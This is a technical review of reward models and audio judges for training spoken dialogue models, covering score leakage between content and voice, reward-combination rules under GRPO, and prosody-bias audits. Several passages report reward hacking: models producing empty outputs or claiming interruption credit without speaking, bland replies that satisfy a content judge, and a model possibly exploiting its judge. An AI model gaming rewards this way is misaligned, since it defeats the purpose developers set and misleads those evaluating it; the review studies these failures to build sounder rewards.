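*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for conversations in which both sides can speak at once. The model assesses whether the assistant's words make sense and whether the assistant speaks at the right time. It doesn't assess tone, so a sensible, perfectly timed reply in a mocking voice could get full marks.

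The reward model from Chen and colleagues analyzes meaning and timing separately in text, but its only score is 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. This score doesn't distinguish a nonsensical reply from a late one when used as a reward. The researchers suggest scoring each axis separately in future work. They had not yet used the model to train a dialogue system.

Most of the training data consisted of scripted dialogues performed by text-to-speech systems. About 60% of these dialogues went well, and 40% contained a deliberate error. The model first learned to find events such as interruptions, then imitated analyses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from transcripts and timestamps. A final stage used GRPO, with half the reward for the format and half for the correct final score. As with the GRPO version of SageLM, the reward did not depend on whether the analyses were right. In a separate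 evaluation of 40 conversations, experts compared the model's reasoning with a correct explanation written in advance and rated the match at 4.1 out of 5.

The model was correct on 98.5% of synthetic dialogues like those in its training data but only 77.3% of the 44 real conversations between people and machines, where it beat GPT-4o by four conversations. Accuracy on the real conversations fell to 56.8% when the final training stage included no real recordings. WavReward and SageLM were also trained mostly or entirely on synthetic data, so their highest scores may not carry over to real users either.

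Within its own domain, the Dual-Axis model has to score whether an assistant's behavior fits the context. An assistant should stop talking if the user interrupts with a new request, but not if the user just says "uh-huh", so a model that always rewards stopping would get the second case wrong.

### How two scores leak into each other

Even when a network has separate outputs for content and delivery, each score can still be affected by what the other measures. Both outputs normally use the same internal features, which can include information about the voice. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examined four audio-language models by training simple classifiers on their internal audio features. In three of them, including a Qwen model, a classifier could recover both intonation and emotion from the features that reach the language model. Prosody can therefore affect a content score unless training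 discourages it.

Training may do the opposite if good words and good voices go together. Suppose a reward model perceives the voice perfectly but the quality of the words only approximately. Measure both qualities in standard deviations, let ρ be their correlation in the training data, and let s² be the variance of the model's error about the words. The linear prediction of content with the smallest squared error then gives the voice this weight:

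weight on voice = ρ × s² / (1 + s² − ρ²)

If ρ = 0.6 and s² = 0.5, the weight on voice is 0.26. A voice one standard deviation nicer then raises the content score by 0.26, even though the words are the same and every content label is correct. The weight on the words is (1 − ρ²) / (1 + s² − ρ²), or 0.56, so the nicer voice can make up for words that are nearly half a standard deviation worse. Voice stops affecting the content score if the model measures the words without error or if voice and words are uncorrelated.

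When labels come from a single listener, the voice can also affect the content rating, and neither condition prevents this. If a voice one standard deviation nicer raises the listener's content rating by h, the best prediction of that rating gives the voice an extra weight of h. Text-only labels like SageLM's avoid this problem. SDiaReward avoids it by labeling each clip according to how it was made, though it has no correctness score for the voice to affect. WavReward's scores were also first based on how the replies were made, but the people who checked the scores could hear the voices.

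The Dual-Axis model has the same weakness as TRACE, because it writes both analyses in one answer and the first can influence the second. SageLM avoids this by using a separate prompt for each aspect.

### Training pairs that break the link

Two kinds of pair help a model learn which score should respond to what. If the words are the same and the delivery differs, only the delivery score should change. If the delivery is the same and the words differ, only the content score should change. The datasets contain these to different degrees:

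| Training data | Same words, different delivery | Same delivery, different words |
|---|---|---|
| WavReward | Similar quality, but not always the same words | Yes, in at least some sets |
| SageLM | Yes, when the task is to read a text aloud | Unclear whether both answers share a voice |
| SDiaReward | Yes, human and synthetic recordings | Yes, formal and casual wording |
| Dual-Axis | Only timing differs, as when a long silence is added | Not a controlled comparison |

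A text-to-speech system also produces more natural pauses and breaths when it reads SDiaReward's casual scripts, so the delivery is not perfectly constant. Changing the words nearly always changes the prosody a little.

Pairs that differ in both content and delivery are also useful, provided that the better content doesn't usually come with the better delivery. SageLM meets this condition in its dialogue tasks by picking two answers at random and assigning their speaking styles separately, so the better answer should have the wrong style about as often as the worse one does.

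WavReward's sets of three may not include irrelevant replies in an unsuitable voice. In the example about British gifts, the irrelevant reply is in the requested language, and the reply with the wrong delivery is relevant. If the other sets follow this pattern, the model could learn to give a score of 3 to any reply in an unsuitable voice, even an irrelevant one. Adding irrelevant replies in unsuitable voices, with a score of 1, would prevent this.

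Training on several replies to the same user seems to help WavReward. When Ji and colleagues trained it with one randomly chosen reply per user instead, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 61.9% on implicit dialogues and from 80.8% to 72.5% on real ones. That version probably also had fewer distinct replies to learn from, so the lack of comparison between replies may not explain the whole drop.

Matched pairs work only if training tells the model what should stay the same. SDiaReward's data contains both kinds, but its Bradley-Terry loss has no label for a tie, and each pair teaches only the criterion on which the two versions differ. Nothing penalizes a colloquialness score that changes with the voice. For a model that scores single replies, a developer could add a penalty for pairs with the same words:

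loss = usual loss + μ × (content score in voice 1 − content score in voice 2)²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. For a pairwise judge like SageLM, the developer can label the same pairs as ties on every content aspect. The penalty needs some ordinary content labels alongside it, because a model that gave every reply the same content score would also satisfy it.

### The missing invariance test

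None of the four papers reports whether a content score stays the same when only the delivery changes. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs can't show this, because a model that uses the voice to judge content will do well wherever the voice reliably predicts content quality.

SageLM is the easiest to test. A developer could take its 728 content comparisons, produce each answer in a flat voice and a warm one, and run SageLM on all four combinations of voices. Its judgment of which answer is more helpful should not depend on which one has the warm voice. Some judgments will change by chance, because Ge and colleagues generate them with some randomness. The developer should therefore repeat the test with identical clips to measure how often this happens, and count only the changes beyond that rate.

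For now, SageLM seems most likely to pass, because its content labels never depended on a voice. But Ge and colleagues discarded training clips that Whisper transcribed badly, leaving clips that are unusually easy to understand, so a hoarse or mumbled reply could affect SageLM's content verdict in ways its training did not cover. WavReward can show only whether a reply falls to the lowest score, SDiaReward has no score for correctness, and the Dual-Axis model's only score is supposed to change with timing.

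*EchoChat*'s reward model scores content and delivery separately, and it comes closer to what a developer needs because Wang and colleagues also give it the user's audio. Both scores still come from one network that receives the reply's audio. Using two networks, one to score content from a corrected transcript and one to score delivery from the conversation's audio, would prevent the voice from affecting the content score through shared features. This would require running a second model and checking a transcript for every practice reply.

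## Combining the scores when training a spoken dialogue model

Even a content score that the voice can't influence doesn't fully protect content, because ordinary GRPO needs a single number for each reply. In *EchoChat*, Wang and colleagues produce that number with a weighted sum:

reward = w × content + (1 − w) × voice match

The content score ranges from 0 to 1. The voice match score is 1 if the emotion in the voice suits the user and 0 otherwise.

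Suppose reply A has excellent content in the wrong tone (content 0.9, voice 0), and reply B has mediocre content in the right tone (content 0.5, voice 1). If content has weight w and voice has weight 1 − w, A earns 0.9w and B earns 0.5w + 1 − w, so A wins only if w is greater than 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71. In general, a matching voice can't make up for a content gap of size g if w is greater than 1 / (1 + g). If content scores are whole numbers out of 5, the smallest gap is 0.2, so the reply with the higher content score always wins if w is above about 0.83. If content scores can take any value, gaps can be arbitrarily small, and only a weight of 1 guarantees this.

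### Weights, products, thresholds and joint passes

Instead of adding the scores, a developer can multiply them, count the voice only once the content passes a threshold, or require both to pass. The table applies each rule to A, B and a third reply, C, which has decent content in the right tone:

| Rule | A: content 0.9, voice 0 | B: content 0.5, voice 1 | C: content 0.7, voice 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
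| Weighted sum, content weight 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Weighted sum, content weight 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Weighted sum, content weight 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Equal weights, but voice counts only if content is at least 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Joint pass: content at least 0.6 and voice 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the weighted sum with a content weight of 0.9 ranks A first, so only that rule passes the trade-off test on these three replies.

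Multiplying the content and delivery scores does worst, because the best possible answer in the wrong tone earns zero, just like a useless answer in any voice. As with majority voting, delivery can completely outweigh content. A gentler version multiplies the content score by 1 + b when the voice matches and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With whole-number scores up to 5, the smallest relative gap is between 4 and 5, so keeping b below 0.25 ensures that a matching voice never lifts an answer above one with better content.

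Multiplying the scores works better when both are graded. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplied a text model's reward by a factor that favored shorter answers. The answers became shorter, and the task reward matched that of ordinary GRPO. Adding a bonus for brevity only above a fixed reward threshold gave worse results and made the answers too short.

Thresholds also help when one goal is much easier than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that a text model in this situation often pursues the easier goal whatever the weights. Giving the reward for the easier goal only when the score for the harder one passed a threshold protected the harder goal better than increasing its weight did. This matters for speech because a model can probably learn a warmer tone more easily than better medical knowledge.

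The threshold in the table stops B but not C, because a better voice can still make up for worse content once a reply passes. A higher threshold prevents this over more of the content scale but leaves fewer replies from which the model can learn good delivery. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that making other rewards conditional on correctness stopped an AI agent from gaming them. It also warns that the method fails when correctness is near zero on almost every attempt, because the model then almost never receives the conditional rewards. A dialogue model that rarely answers hard questions well would learn little about how to sound when answering them.

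A joint pass suits tasks with a definite end state. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents with a product of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent updated a database correctly and told the user every required detail. None of the conditions concerns how the agent sounds. In open conversation, a joint pass prevents a good voice from making up for a failed answer, but differences in content above the threshold don't affect the reward, and A gets no credit. The Dual-Axis model's single pass-or-fail score has the same weakness.

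### When every reply gets the same content score

GRPO can undo a careful choice of weights. Suppose that all the replies in a group get the same content score. Subtracting the group's average removes the content term, which leaves

advantage = (1 − w) × (voice match − average voice match) / ((1 − w) × standard deviation of voice match)

When all the replies have the same content score, the delivery weight, 1 − w, cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage. If four replies all score 4 out of 5 for content and only one has a matching voice, that reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the delivery weight is 0.5 or 0.01.

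Normalization doesn't change the order of the replies within a group, so A still beats C if the content weight is 0.9. The problem is that when the replies in a group tie on content, the group pushes the model towards a better voice as hard as another group pushes it towards a better answer.

Letting delivery break ties in the content score can do damage because answers with equal scores can differ in content. For example, an answer that tells the user to check with a pharmacist and one that leaves this out might both get a 4. If delivery is unrelated to such differences, the errors roughly average out over many groups. If vaguer answers tend to sound warmer, training favors vagueness until the content score drops to the next level. A finer content score makes ties rarer.

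Yang and colleagues found that when they sampled only two replies per prompt, both often got the same score, which left the model nothing to learn from. If they had added a separate delivery score to tied content scores, delivery alone would have determined which reply scored higher in many of those pairs. Ties are likely to become more common as training moves most replies towards the top of the content scale.

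A near tie has a similar effect, because a score's influence depends on its weight times its spread within the group. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a system that turns music notation into programs, notes that the score with the larger spread can dominate despite a small weight. In a spoken dialogue model, content scores might have a standard deviation of 0.1 and yes-or-no voice scores one of 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, content contributes 0.08 and voice 0.10.

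One remedy is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small delivery weight stays small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) does this for every method it compares. Liu and colleagues tried the same change on a task that rewarded a text model for calling software tools correctly and in the right format. Correctness improved as much as with ordinary GRPO, but the model failed to learn the format, and a spoken dialogue model could similarly fail to learn good delivery.

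The remedy that Liu and colleagues prefer is to normalize each score separately and then apply the weights:

advantage = w × normalized content + (1 − w) × normalized voice match

A further normalization across the whole batch keeps the size of the numbers stable. If all the responses in a group tie on content, the content term is zero, and the voice term keeps its small weight relative to other groups. On a difficult mathematics test, this method raised one small model's accuracy by up to 6.3% compared with GRPO and kept more of its answers short.

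With separate normalization, a content weight above 0.83 no longer guarantees that the better answer wins. If only one reply in eight has a matching voice, the standard deviation of the voice scores is 0.33, so that reply's voice lead grows from 1 to 3.0 after normalization. If content scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a content gap of 0.2 becomes 0.5. With a content weight of 0.85, the content lead contributes 0.43 and the voice lead 0.45, so the reply with the matching voice beats one whose content score is 0.2 higher.

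Equal weights can erase the training signal under either method. Suppose that two replies are correct but in the wrong tone, and a third is wrong but in the right tone. With equal weights, all three have the same total, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that summing before normalizing always discards this kind of information. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern to show the benefit of separate normalization, but here the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they still cancel when weighted equally.

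*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) avoids the problem of scale by assigning each prompt to one reward at random. In dialogue, unlike text-to-speech, nothing would stop the words from getting worse on prompts assigned to the voice reward.

### Training with one reward for words and voice

EchoChat starts from an existing model, Kimi-Audio. Wang and colleagues first train it on 100,000 example dialogues, then use GRPO with four replies per prompt. On their own benchmark, an automatic judge gave Kimi-Audio 3.45 out of 5 for content and 3.42 for audio, and gave the finished model 4.61 and 4.65. Human raters also scored the finished model higher for content, 4.9 to 3.4, but they rated only 20 samples from each model.

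These gains include the effect of the example dialogues. The comparison that isolates GRPO reports only the sum of the content and audio scores, which rose from 8.64 to 9.26 out of 10. All of that increase could have come from the audio score. A version without the reward for the spoken response scored 8.40, so that reward clearly helped, but the sum doesn't show whether it improved the content.

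The weighted sum is surprising because EchoChat uses thresholds elsewhere. Before replying, the model writes down what emotion it hears, what the user needs and how to help. A later step earns credit only if the earlier steps pass. Without these thresholds, 36% of errors carried through to later steps, compared with 21% in the full system. Wang and colleagues could treat the voice match the same way, counting it only if the content passes.

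Yang and colleagues' ParaS2S uses a single judge score from 1 to 5 for both words and tone, so it has no separate scores to combine. Good content in a tone that adds nothing gets a 4, and a cheerful response to a sad user gets a 1. Factual accuracy isn't a criterion at any of the five levels, so a false but sympathetic answer could get a 5.

The base model, also Kimi-Audio, scored 2.35. Training on examples raised this to 3.96, and GRPO raised it to 4.38. Yang and colleagues checked general ability with VoiceBench, a set of spoken questions and instructions, but there is no separate content score before and after training. They found that a penalty for moving too far from the starting model was essential. Without it, VoiceBench performance dropped significantly, while too strong a penalty prevented the model from learning to respond to tone. The penalty limits how much content can deteriorate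 but doesn't reward better answers.

Ten listeners who had not seen the scoring rules rated the models 2.70, 4.00 and 4.30 at the same three stages. GRPO improved the automatic score by about 11% but the listeners' ratings by less than 8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that untrained listeners are more forgiving of a slightly wrong tone. The model may also have learned to exploit the judge, whose scores correlated at only 0.72 with experts' scores when it had to infer the user's tone from the audio.

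Tyagi and colleagues report clearer cases of reward hacking in a model that listens while it speaks. A reward for stopping when the user interrupts gave credit to a model that had never started talking, so they also required the model to have started speaking. In separate trials, when they rewarded only prompt responses, that reward reached 0.67, but the model scored zero on a broader conversation test and 25 of its 96 outputs were empty. Rewarding only the text left 47 outputs empty, rewarding only audio quality left 41, and a combined reward left 4. Ignoring delivery completely is therefore also risky, even if content matters most.

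### Separate pairs for words and voice

Training on preference pairs can avoid the need for a combined score. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, DPO makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. The researchers built 165,700 pairs from recorded telephone conversations: 51,100 for content, 32,000 for audio quality, 61,000 for intelligibility and 21,600 for emotion.

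The dialogue model writes its reply as text before speaking it. For the content pairs, a language model scored ten written replies, and DPO changed only the probability of the text. For the other pairs, the dialogue model spoke the same text ten times. Automatic tools then chose a better and a worse recording by estimated naturalness, transcription errors or emotion.

The chosen and rejected replies in each emotion pair therefore share the same written words. The chosen one is the recording whose emotion is closest to that of the person who spoke at that point in the original call. Training on these pairs can't teach the model to accept worse wording for a better voice, so the design passes the trade-off test within each pair. The spoken words can still differ slightly, because a recording can garble or skip a word. The person in the call also said something different from the model's reply,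 so the emotion that suited their words may not suit the model's.

The table shows results before training, after training on the pairs for one quality, and after training on several kinds together. Each figure in the second row comes from the model trained for that quality:

| Training pairs | Content, out of 10 | Estimated naturalness | Word error rate | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
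| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One quality only | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Content, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Adding the delivery pairs barely affected the content score. The gain in content score over the original model is small and came mostly from fewer bad replies. The share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1% with content pairs alone and to 7.5% with all four kinds. The judge that chose the content pairs and the judge that scored the results were two sizes of the same language model, Qwen2.5, so they may share biases. Measuring content after training on the delivery pairs alone would be a more direct test, but the results don't include this.

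Emotion got worse when the model trained on all the scores at once. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content judge gave higher scores to safe, generic replies, which leave less room for expression. When a user began to describe a problem they had going into teaching, the trained model answered, "Yeah, I think that's true." This resembles reward hacking, since a bland reply can be coherent and relevant without moving the conversation forward.

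Another possible cause is that only 13% of the pairs concerned emotion. The score is an average rank among five systems, so it shows that the jointly trained model often ranked below the original, but not by how much. Separate pairs prevent direct trade-offs between words and voice, but all the pairs still change the same network, so training for one quality can damage another.

### Different updates for words and sound

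In *WavAlign*, Chen and colleagues apply GRPO only to the text tokens. For the speech tokens, they use supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example recordings. This keeps a reward meant for the words from disturbing the voice.

One of their reasons is that automatic judges are less reliable about sound than content. The team generated about eight replies to each prompt and compared the judges' rankings with people's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.58 on content but only 0.15 to 0.29 on acoustic quality. A reply also contains far more speech tokens than text tokens, so a noisy score gets spread over many small decisions about sound.

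The next table compares versions trained from VITA-Audio, a model that alternates between text and speech tokens. Content is the average of four VoiceBench tests, and expressiveness is a score out of 5:

| GRPO applies to | Share of GRPO in training | Content | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO (original model) | – | 51.9 | 2.55 |
| All tokens | 50% | 48.7 | 2.48 |
| Text tokens | 50% | 52.6 | 2.60 |
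| Text tokens | 30% | 49.9 | 2.72 |
| All tokens | Adaptive | 48.8 | 2.50 |
| Text tokens | Adaptive | 55.2 | 2.92 |

Applying GRPO to all tokens made both content and expressiveness worse than in the original model. Applying it only to text tokens improved both when GRPO's share of the training was 50% or adaptive, but a 30% share raised expressiveness and lowered content. The adaptive version increases GRPO's share when at least one reply is good and the scores differ widely. Otherwise, it relies more on supervised training. On separate knowledge and reasoning tests, the adaptive version raised VITA-Audio's average from 55.0 to 57.6 and Kimi-Audio's from 69.1 to 70.8. These content tests grade the written output, so they would miss an answer written correctly but pronounced badly. In a blind comparison with the original VITA-Audio, however, people found the trained model's spoken replies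 more helpful 64% of the time and less helpful 20%.

The adaptive share also partly protects against the tie effect. If all the replies get nearly the same score, the formula gives a GRPO share close to zero. But the team smooths the share over time, keeping 90% of its previous value at each step, so a group of near ties can still have a substantial effect.

Restricting GRPO to text tokens doesn't ensure that the reward reflects the text. *WavAlign* gives each spoken reply a single score, and its prompt for overall quality covers both content and delivery. A warm voice can therefore raise the score of a vague reply and make its words more likely. The restriction could make this worse, because the model can then respond to a reward for its voice only by changing what it says. *WavAlign* also includes a prompt that instructs the judge to ignore the sound completely. Using that prompt on a transcript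 would be safer.

A more obvious flaw in the DPO experiments is that the team chose the better and worse reply in each pair by averaging the content and acoustic scores, each out of 5. A reply with 2 for content and 5 for acoustics averages 3.5, so it beats a reply with 4 and 2, which averages 3. The 0.5 gap is just large enough for the pair to enter the training data. Half of the average also comes from the acoustic score, which agreed poorly with human judgments.

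When DPO used these pairs to update all tokens, VITA-Audio's score on the knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 55.0 to 35.1, and its expressiveness fell from 2.55 to 1.22. Updating only the text tokens with the same pairs left the scores almost unchanged, at 54.4 and 2.56. The drops therefore came mainly from applying the preferences to the speech tokens, and bad pairs alone can't explain them.

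Combining Arora and colleagues' matched recordings with *WavAlign*'s separate updates would address most of these problems. For each prompt, the dialogue model would write several replies, and a judge would compare them using only the text and a description of the user's tone. That comparison would update the text tokens. The model would then speak one of the replies several times, and a judge that hears the user would compare the recordings to update the speech tokens. The scores from each comparison would be normalized separately, so replies that tied on content would produce no update to the text tokens, and better delivery could not reinforce worse wording.

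This requires a model that produces text along with its speech, and more samples for every prompt. The developer would still have to check that the spoken words match the written ones, and that training the speech tokens doesn't make the answers worse, since text and speech share parts of the network. The speech updates would also need a better judge of delivery than Gemini 2.5 Pro was in these tests. Until one is available, supervised training on well-chosen recordings is probably the safer way to improve the voice.

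## Testing whether judges prefer certain prosody

A developer who updates words and sound separately still needs a judge for each, and needs to know what affects each judge's scores. To test whether loudness affects them, for example, the developer has to change only the loudness.

### The fixed-words audit

To audit a judge, the developer pairs each clip with a second version that has the same words but differs in one property of the sound. Everything else should match, including the speaker, the silence at each end and the volume, unless loudness is the property being tested. The judge compares the two versions in both orders. The changed clip gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the preference rate is the average of these scores over both orders and all the pairs. A rate of 0.5 means that the change made no difference on average.

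Playing both orders prevents a judge's habit of picking one position from looking like a preference for a sound, but it can also hide a real preference. A pair that the judge decides by position always contributes 0.5, so

preference rate = 0.5 × share of pairs decided by position + share decided by sound × changed clip's win rate in those pairs

If a judge chooses by position in 80% of pairs and picks the changed clip in all the rest, its win rate is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A win rate slightly above 0.5 can therefore come from a weak preference or from a strong one that position usually overrides.

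Whether a shift in a judge's score is an error depends on what the judge is rating. For correctness, the shift is an error even if human listeners share it, unless the tone changes the meaning. For speech quality, the same comparison with human listeners shows how large the shift should be. A shift caused by loudness is an error in both cases. Listeners may prefer a louder clip, but anyone can turn up the volume, so loudness shouldn't raise a model's score.

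### Six judges of speech quality

Huo and colleagues ran this kind of audit on six judges. Two come from *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which had 69 annotators compare the naturalness of 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips, each pair speaking the same text. SpeechJudge-BTRM gives each clip a single score using the Bradley-Terry method, and SpeechJudge-GRM compares two clips and explains its choice. On 1,000 test pairs where the annotators agreed, SpeechJudge-BTRM picked the more natural clip 72.7% of the time and SpeechJudge-GRM 77.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general-purpose model tested, picked it 69.1% of the time.

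The other four judges rate overall speech quality. *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained SQ-LLM on 32,207 clips in several languages. *UniSRM* was trained mostly on scores from Gemini models, and people checked the examples for its final training stage. Huo and colleagues used the last two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extra training.

For the loudness test, the team used four text-to-speech systems to voice 80 sentences, then made each clip 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter. An increase of 6 decibels doubles the height of the sound wave. For the emotion test, they used 800 recordings of 10 people, who each read 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. They set these recordings to the same loudness and trimmed the silence.

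Unlike a fixed-words audit, a third test changed the words. It used 149 pairs of sentences with roughly the same meaning, one concise and one richer, both spoken by the same voice. For example, a richer sentence about the name Perth was shortened to "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide".

Fifteen native or near-native English speakers then judged 30 pairs each, giving 449 valid judgments. They chose the clip with better naturalness and speech quality, or declared a tie.

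### What judges and listeners preferred

The table shows preference rates for the changed clip. The judges' figures leave out SpeechJudge-BTRM, which can't compare two clips directly.

| Comparison | Mean of five judges | Range across judges | Listeners | 95% interval for listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder against original | 0.578 | 0.541–0.616 | 0.612 | 0.548–0.671 |
| Richer against concise wording | 0.707 | 0.570–0.846 | 0.547 | 0.464–0.627 |
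| Happy against neutral | 0.531 | 0.470–0.598 | 0.407 | 0.326–0.488 |
| Sad against neutral | 0.403 | 0.328–0.555 | 0.217 | 0.129–0.320 |

All five judges favoured the louder clip, though on average slightly less than listeners did. A judge that perfectly predicted these listeners would therefore reward loudness more than the five judges did on average. The size of the effect may depend on the starting volume. The original clips were 7 decibels quieter than the emotional recordings, and turning up a quiet clip probably helps more than turning up one that is already at a comfortable volume.

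Judges preferred richer wording much more strongly than listeners, who chose it about half the time. Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. When Huo and colleagues padded the concise clip with silence to match the length of the richer one, the padded clip had a win rate of only 0.41 against the unpadded version. Repeating the concise speech instead gave a win rate of 0.46. The richer clip still had a win rate of 0.70 against the padded one. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence it lowered its preference for richer wording only from 0.701 to 0.695.

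Here the words affect a score for sound, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Using such a judge as a delivery reward could push a dialogue model towards more elaborate sentences, although Cho and colleagues found that listeners wanted shorter answers that were easier to follow.

Listeners penalised sad speech more than the judges did, so the judges' penalty is not excessive as a measure of speech quality. UniSRM was the only judge that slightly favoured sad clips, at 0.555. This may be because its developers trained it on emotional recordings from the same collection, which they labelled as winners in scenes that suited the emotion. Its training data may therefore also include some of the test recordings.

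Judges differed most clearly from listeners on happy speech. Three judges significantly favoured it, and the other two were close to even. Listeners leaned towards neutral speech, but that result is less certain because the interval in the table excludes 0.5, while a separate significance test did not find a clear preference.

UniSRM's rate of 0.598 for happy speech also understates how strongly it responded to the happy delivery. Its results on the emotional pairs differed by about 0.80 between the two orders. If the happy pairs were typical, position decided roughly 80% of them, and the happy clip won nearly all of the rest.

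The human figures are rough, because listeners heard only 12 to 18 pairs of each kind, while the judges compared 80 to 400. Some of the gap could come from which pairs listeners heard. Listeners also often disagreed with each other, and on average a listener's answer matched the most common answer for that pair only 48% of the time.

Huo and colleagues found that the judges had no stable preference for one gender or for North American over British accents, and that the judges built on Qwen models did not favour Qwen's synthetic voices. These results cover a small set of English voices, so they don't establish that the judges are fair to other speakers.

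### Why comparisons reveal more than single scores

The same changes often had little effect when a judge scored each clip alone. SQ-LLM gave clips the same scores after a 6-decibel increase, yet chose the louder clip at a rate of 0.591 in direct comparisons. It scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so rounding usually hides a small advantage that can decide a comparison.

Separate scores are also noisier. A model may score a little more strictly on one call than on the next, which can hide a small effect of loudness. When it receives both clips together, it applies the same standard to both. Changing the loudness had no statistically significant effect on the two Gemini models' separate scores, although both models favoured the louder clip in comparisons.

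The contrast between scores and comparisons was largest for silence. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip left UniSRM's scores unchanged in 86% of cases, but in comparisons the padded clip's preference rate was only 0.069.

Comparisons are not always more sensitive than single scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clips about 0.6 points out of 10 higher when they had an extra half-second of silence at each end, but showed almost no preference for them in comparisons. Developers should therefore audit a judge in the format that training will use, which for GRPO is usually single scores. Whole-number scores may hide a loudness bias, in which case training won't reward it, but a reward model with a continuous scale can pass on small differences. SpeechJudge-BTRM's score fell by 0.54 when a clip became 6 decibels quieter, and GRPO would magnify that difference if the replies were otherwise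 tied.

### Why the written reasons rarely help

Five of the judges can generate explanations of their decisions, but reading these would not have revealed the biases. Huo and colleagues searched the explanations for words that named each change. About 1% of UniSRM's explanations for the padded clips contained "silence", "padding" or similar words, although the padding nearly always decided the result. All of its explanations contained general words such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality".

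Repetition was easier for the judges to name, perhaps because it changes the transcript. Four judges mentioned it in 6% to 28% of explanations, but mentioning it didn't reliably mean penalizing it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the repetition, the clip containing it lost 12% of the time, compared with 14% when the model didn't mention it.

Some explanations described the sound accurately but drew the wrong conclusion. SpeechJudge-GRM scored two readings by the same speaker, giving the neutral one 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2. Its explanation listed the sad clip's flat pitch, slow pace and pauses, then called the voice robotic without mentioning that a sad person might sound like this.

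The way developers train these judges probably contributes. SpeechJudge-GRM first learned to imitate explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its reinforcement learning then rewarded only the final choice. UniSRM's training also rewarded correct scores for each aspect, but not identifying the sounds that justified them. Under either scheme, a judge can do well with explanations that would fit almost any clip.

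Searching explanations for words has limits, since "prosody" could refer to a real difference in pitch or pace. The model may also have detected the change even when the word is missing, but a person reading the explanation couldn't tell why the clip won.

### When a judge does not react

A preference rate near 0.5 can mean that the judge detected the change and correctly ignored it, or that it didn't detect the change. Either is acceptable for a content score. A delivery score needs a judge that can detect the difference, so a developer should also ask the judge which clip sounds happier or faster.

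*Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four audio-language models can detect errors introduced into speech, such as stress on the wrong syllable, a question with a statement's intonation, and a cheerful voice for news of a death. After three linguists labelled the clips, 860 remained, covering ten kinds of error. The models detected errors in individual words better than errors in prosody or emotion, but none reliably detected the full range, and the results depended on the prompt.

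A judge can also respond to a change by adjusting the wrong score. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) distorted eight customer-service recordings by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave. Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its prosody score by at least a point on four recordings and its audio-clarity score on none. Human raters lowered clarity on all eight and prosody on none. Eight recordings are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that an audit should record every score the judge gives, not only the one that should change.

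### When the question is safety

Huo and colleagues asked about naturalness or speech quality, so their results can't show whether a happy or loud voice makes an answer seem more correct or helpful. *LALM-as-a-Judge* comes closer because its judges assess what the speakers say. Each judge gives a spoken dialogue a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The researchers made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 safe dialogues by replacing one turn in each version, covering eight kinds of harm at five levels of severity.

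The researchers measured the judges' sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the average drop in score from the safe dialogues to the unsafe ones, at the severity level where that drop is smallest. Specificity is the share of pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order. The next table shows how much prosody changed each measure when the words matched. In the masked version, the researchers reversed the audio in 160-millisecond chunks, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps the overall rhythm and the rise and fall in energy.

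| Judge | Sensitivity, clear audio | Sensitivity, masked audio | Specificity, clear audio | Specificity, masked audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON | −0.055 | −0.088 | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.005 | −0.007 | −0.087 | −0.076 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.015 |

A judge that reads only the text showed no effect because the text doesn't change. MERaLiON's sensitivity is around 0.2 on ordinary audio, so a change of 0.055 is substantial. For Qwen2-Audio, prosody mainly affected the ordering of severity levels. Audio Flamingo 3 changed little on either measure. Most of the larger effects remained when the words were unintelligible, so they can't come only from the judges mishearing words.

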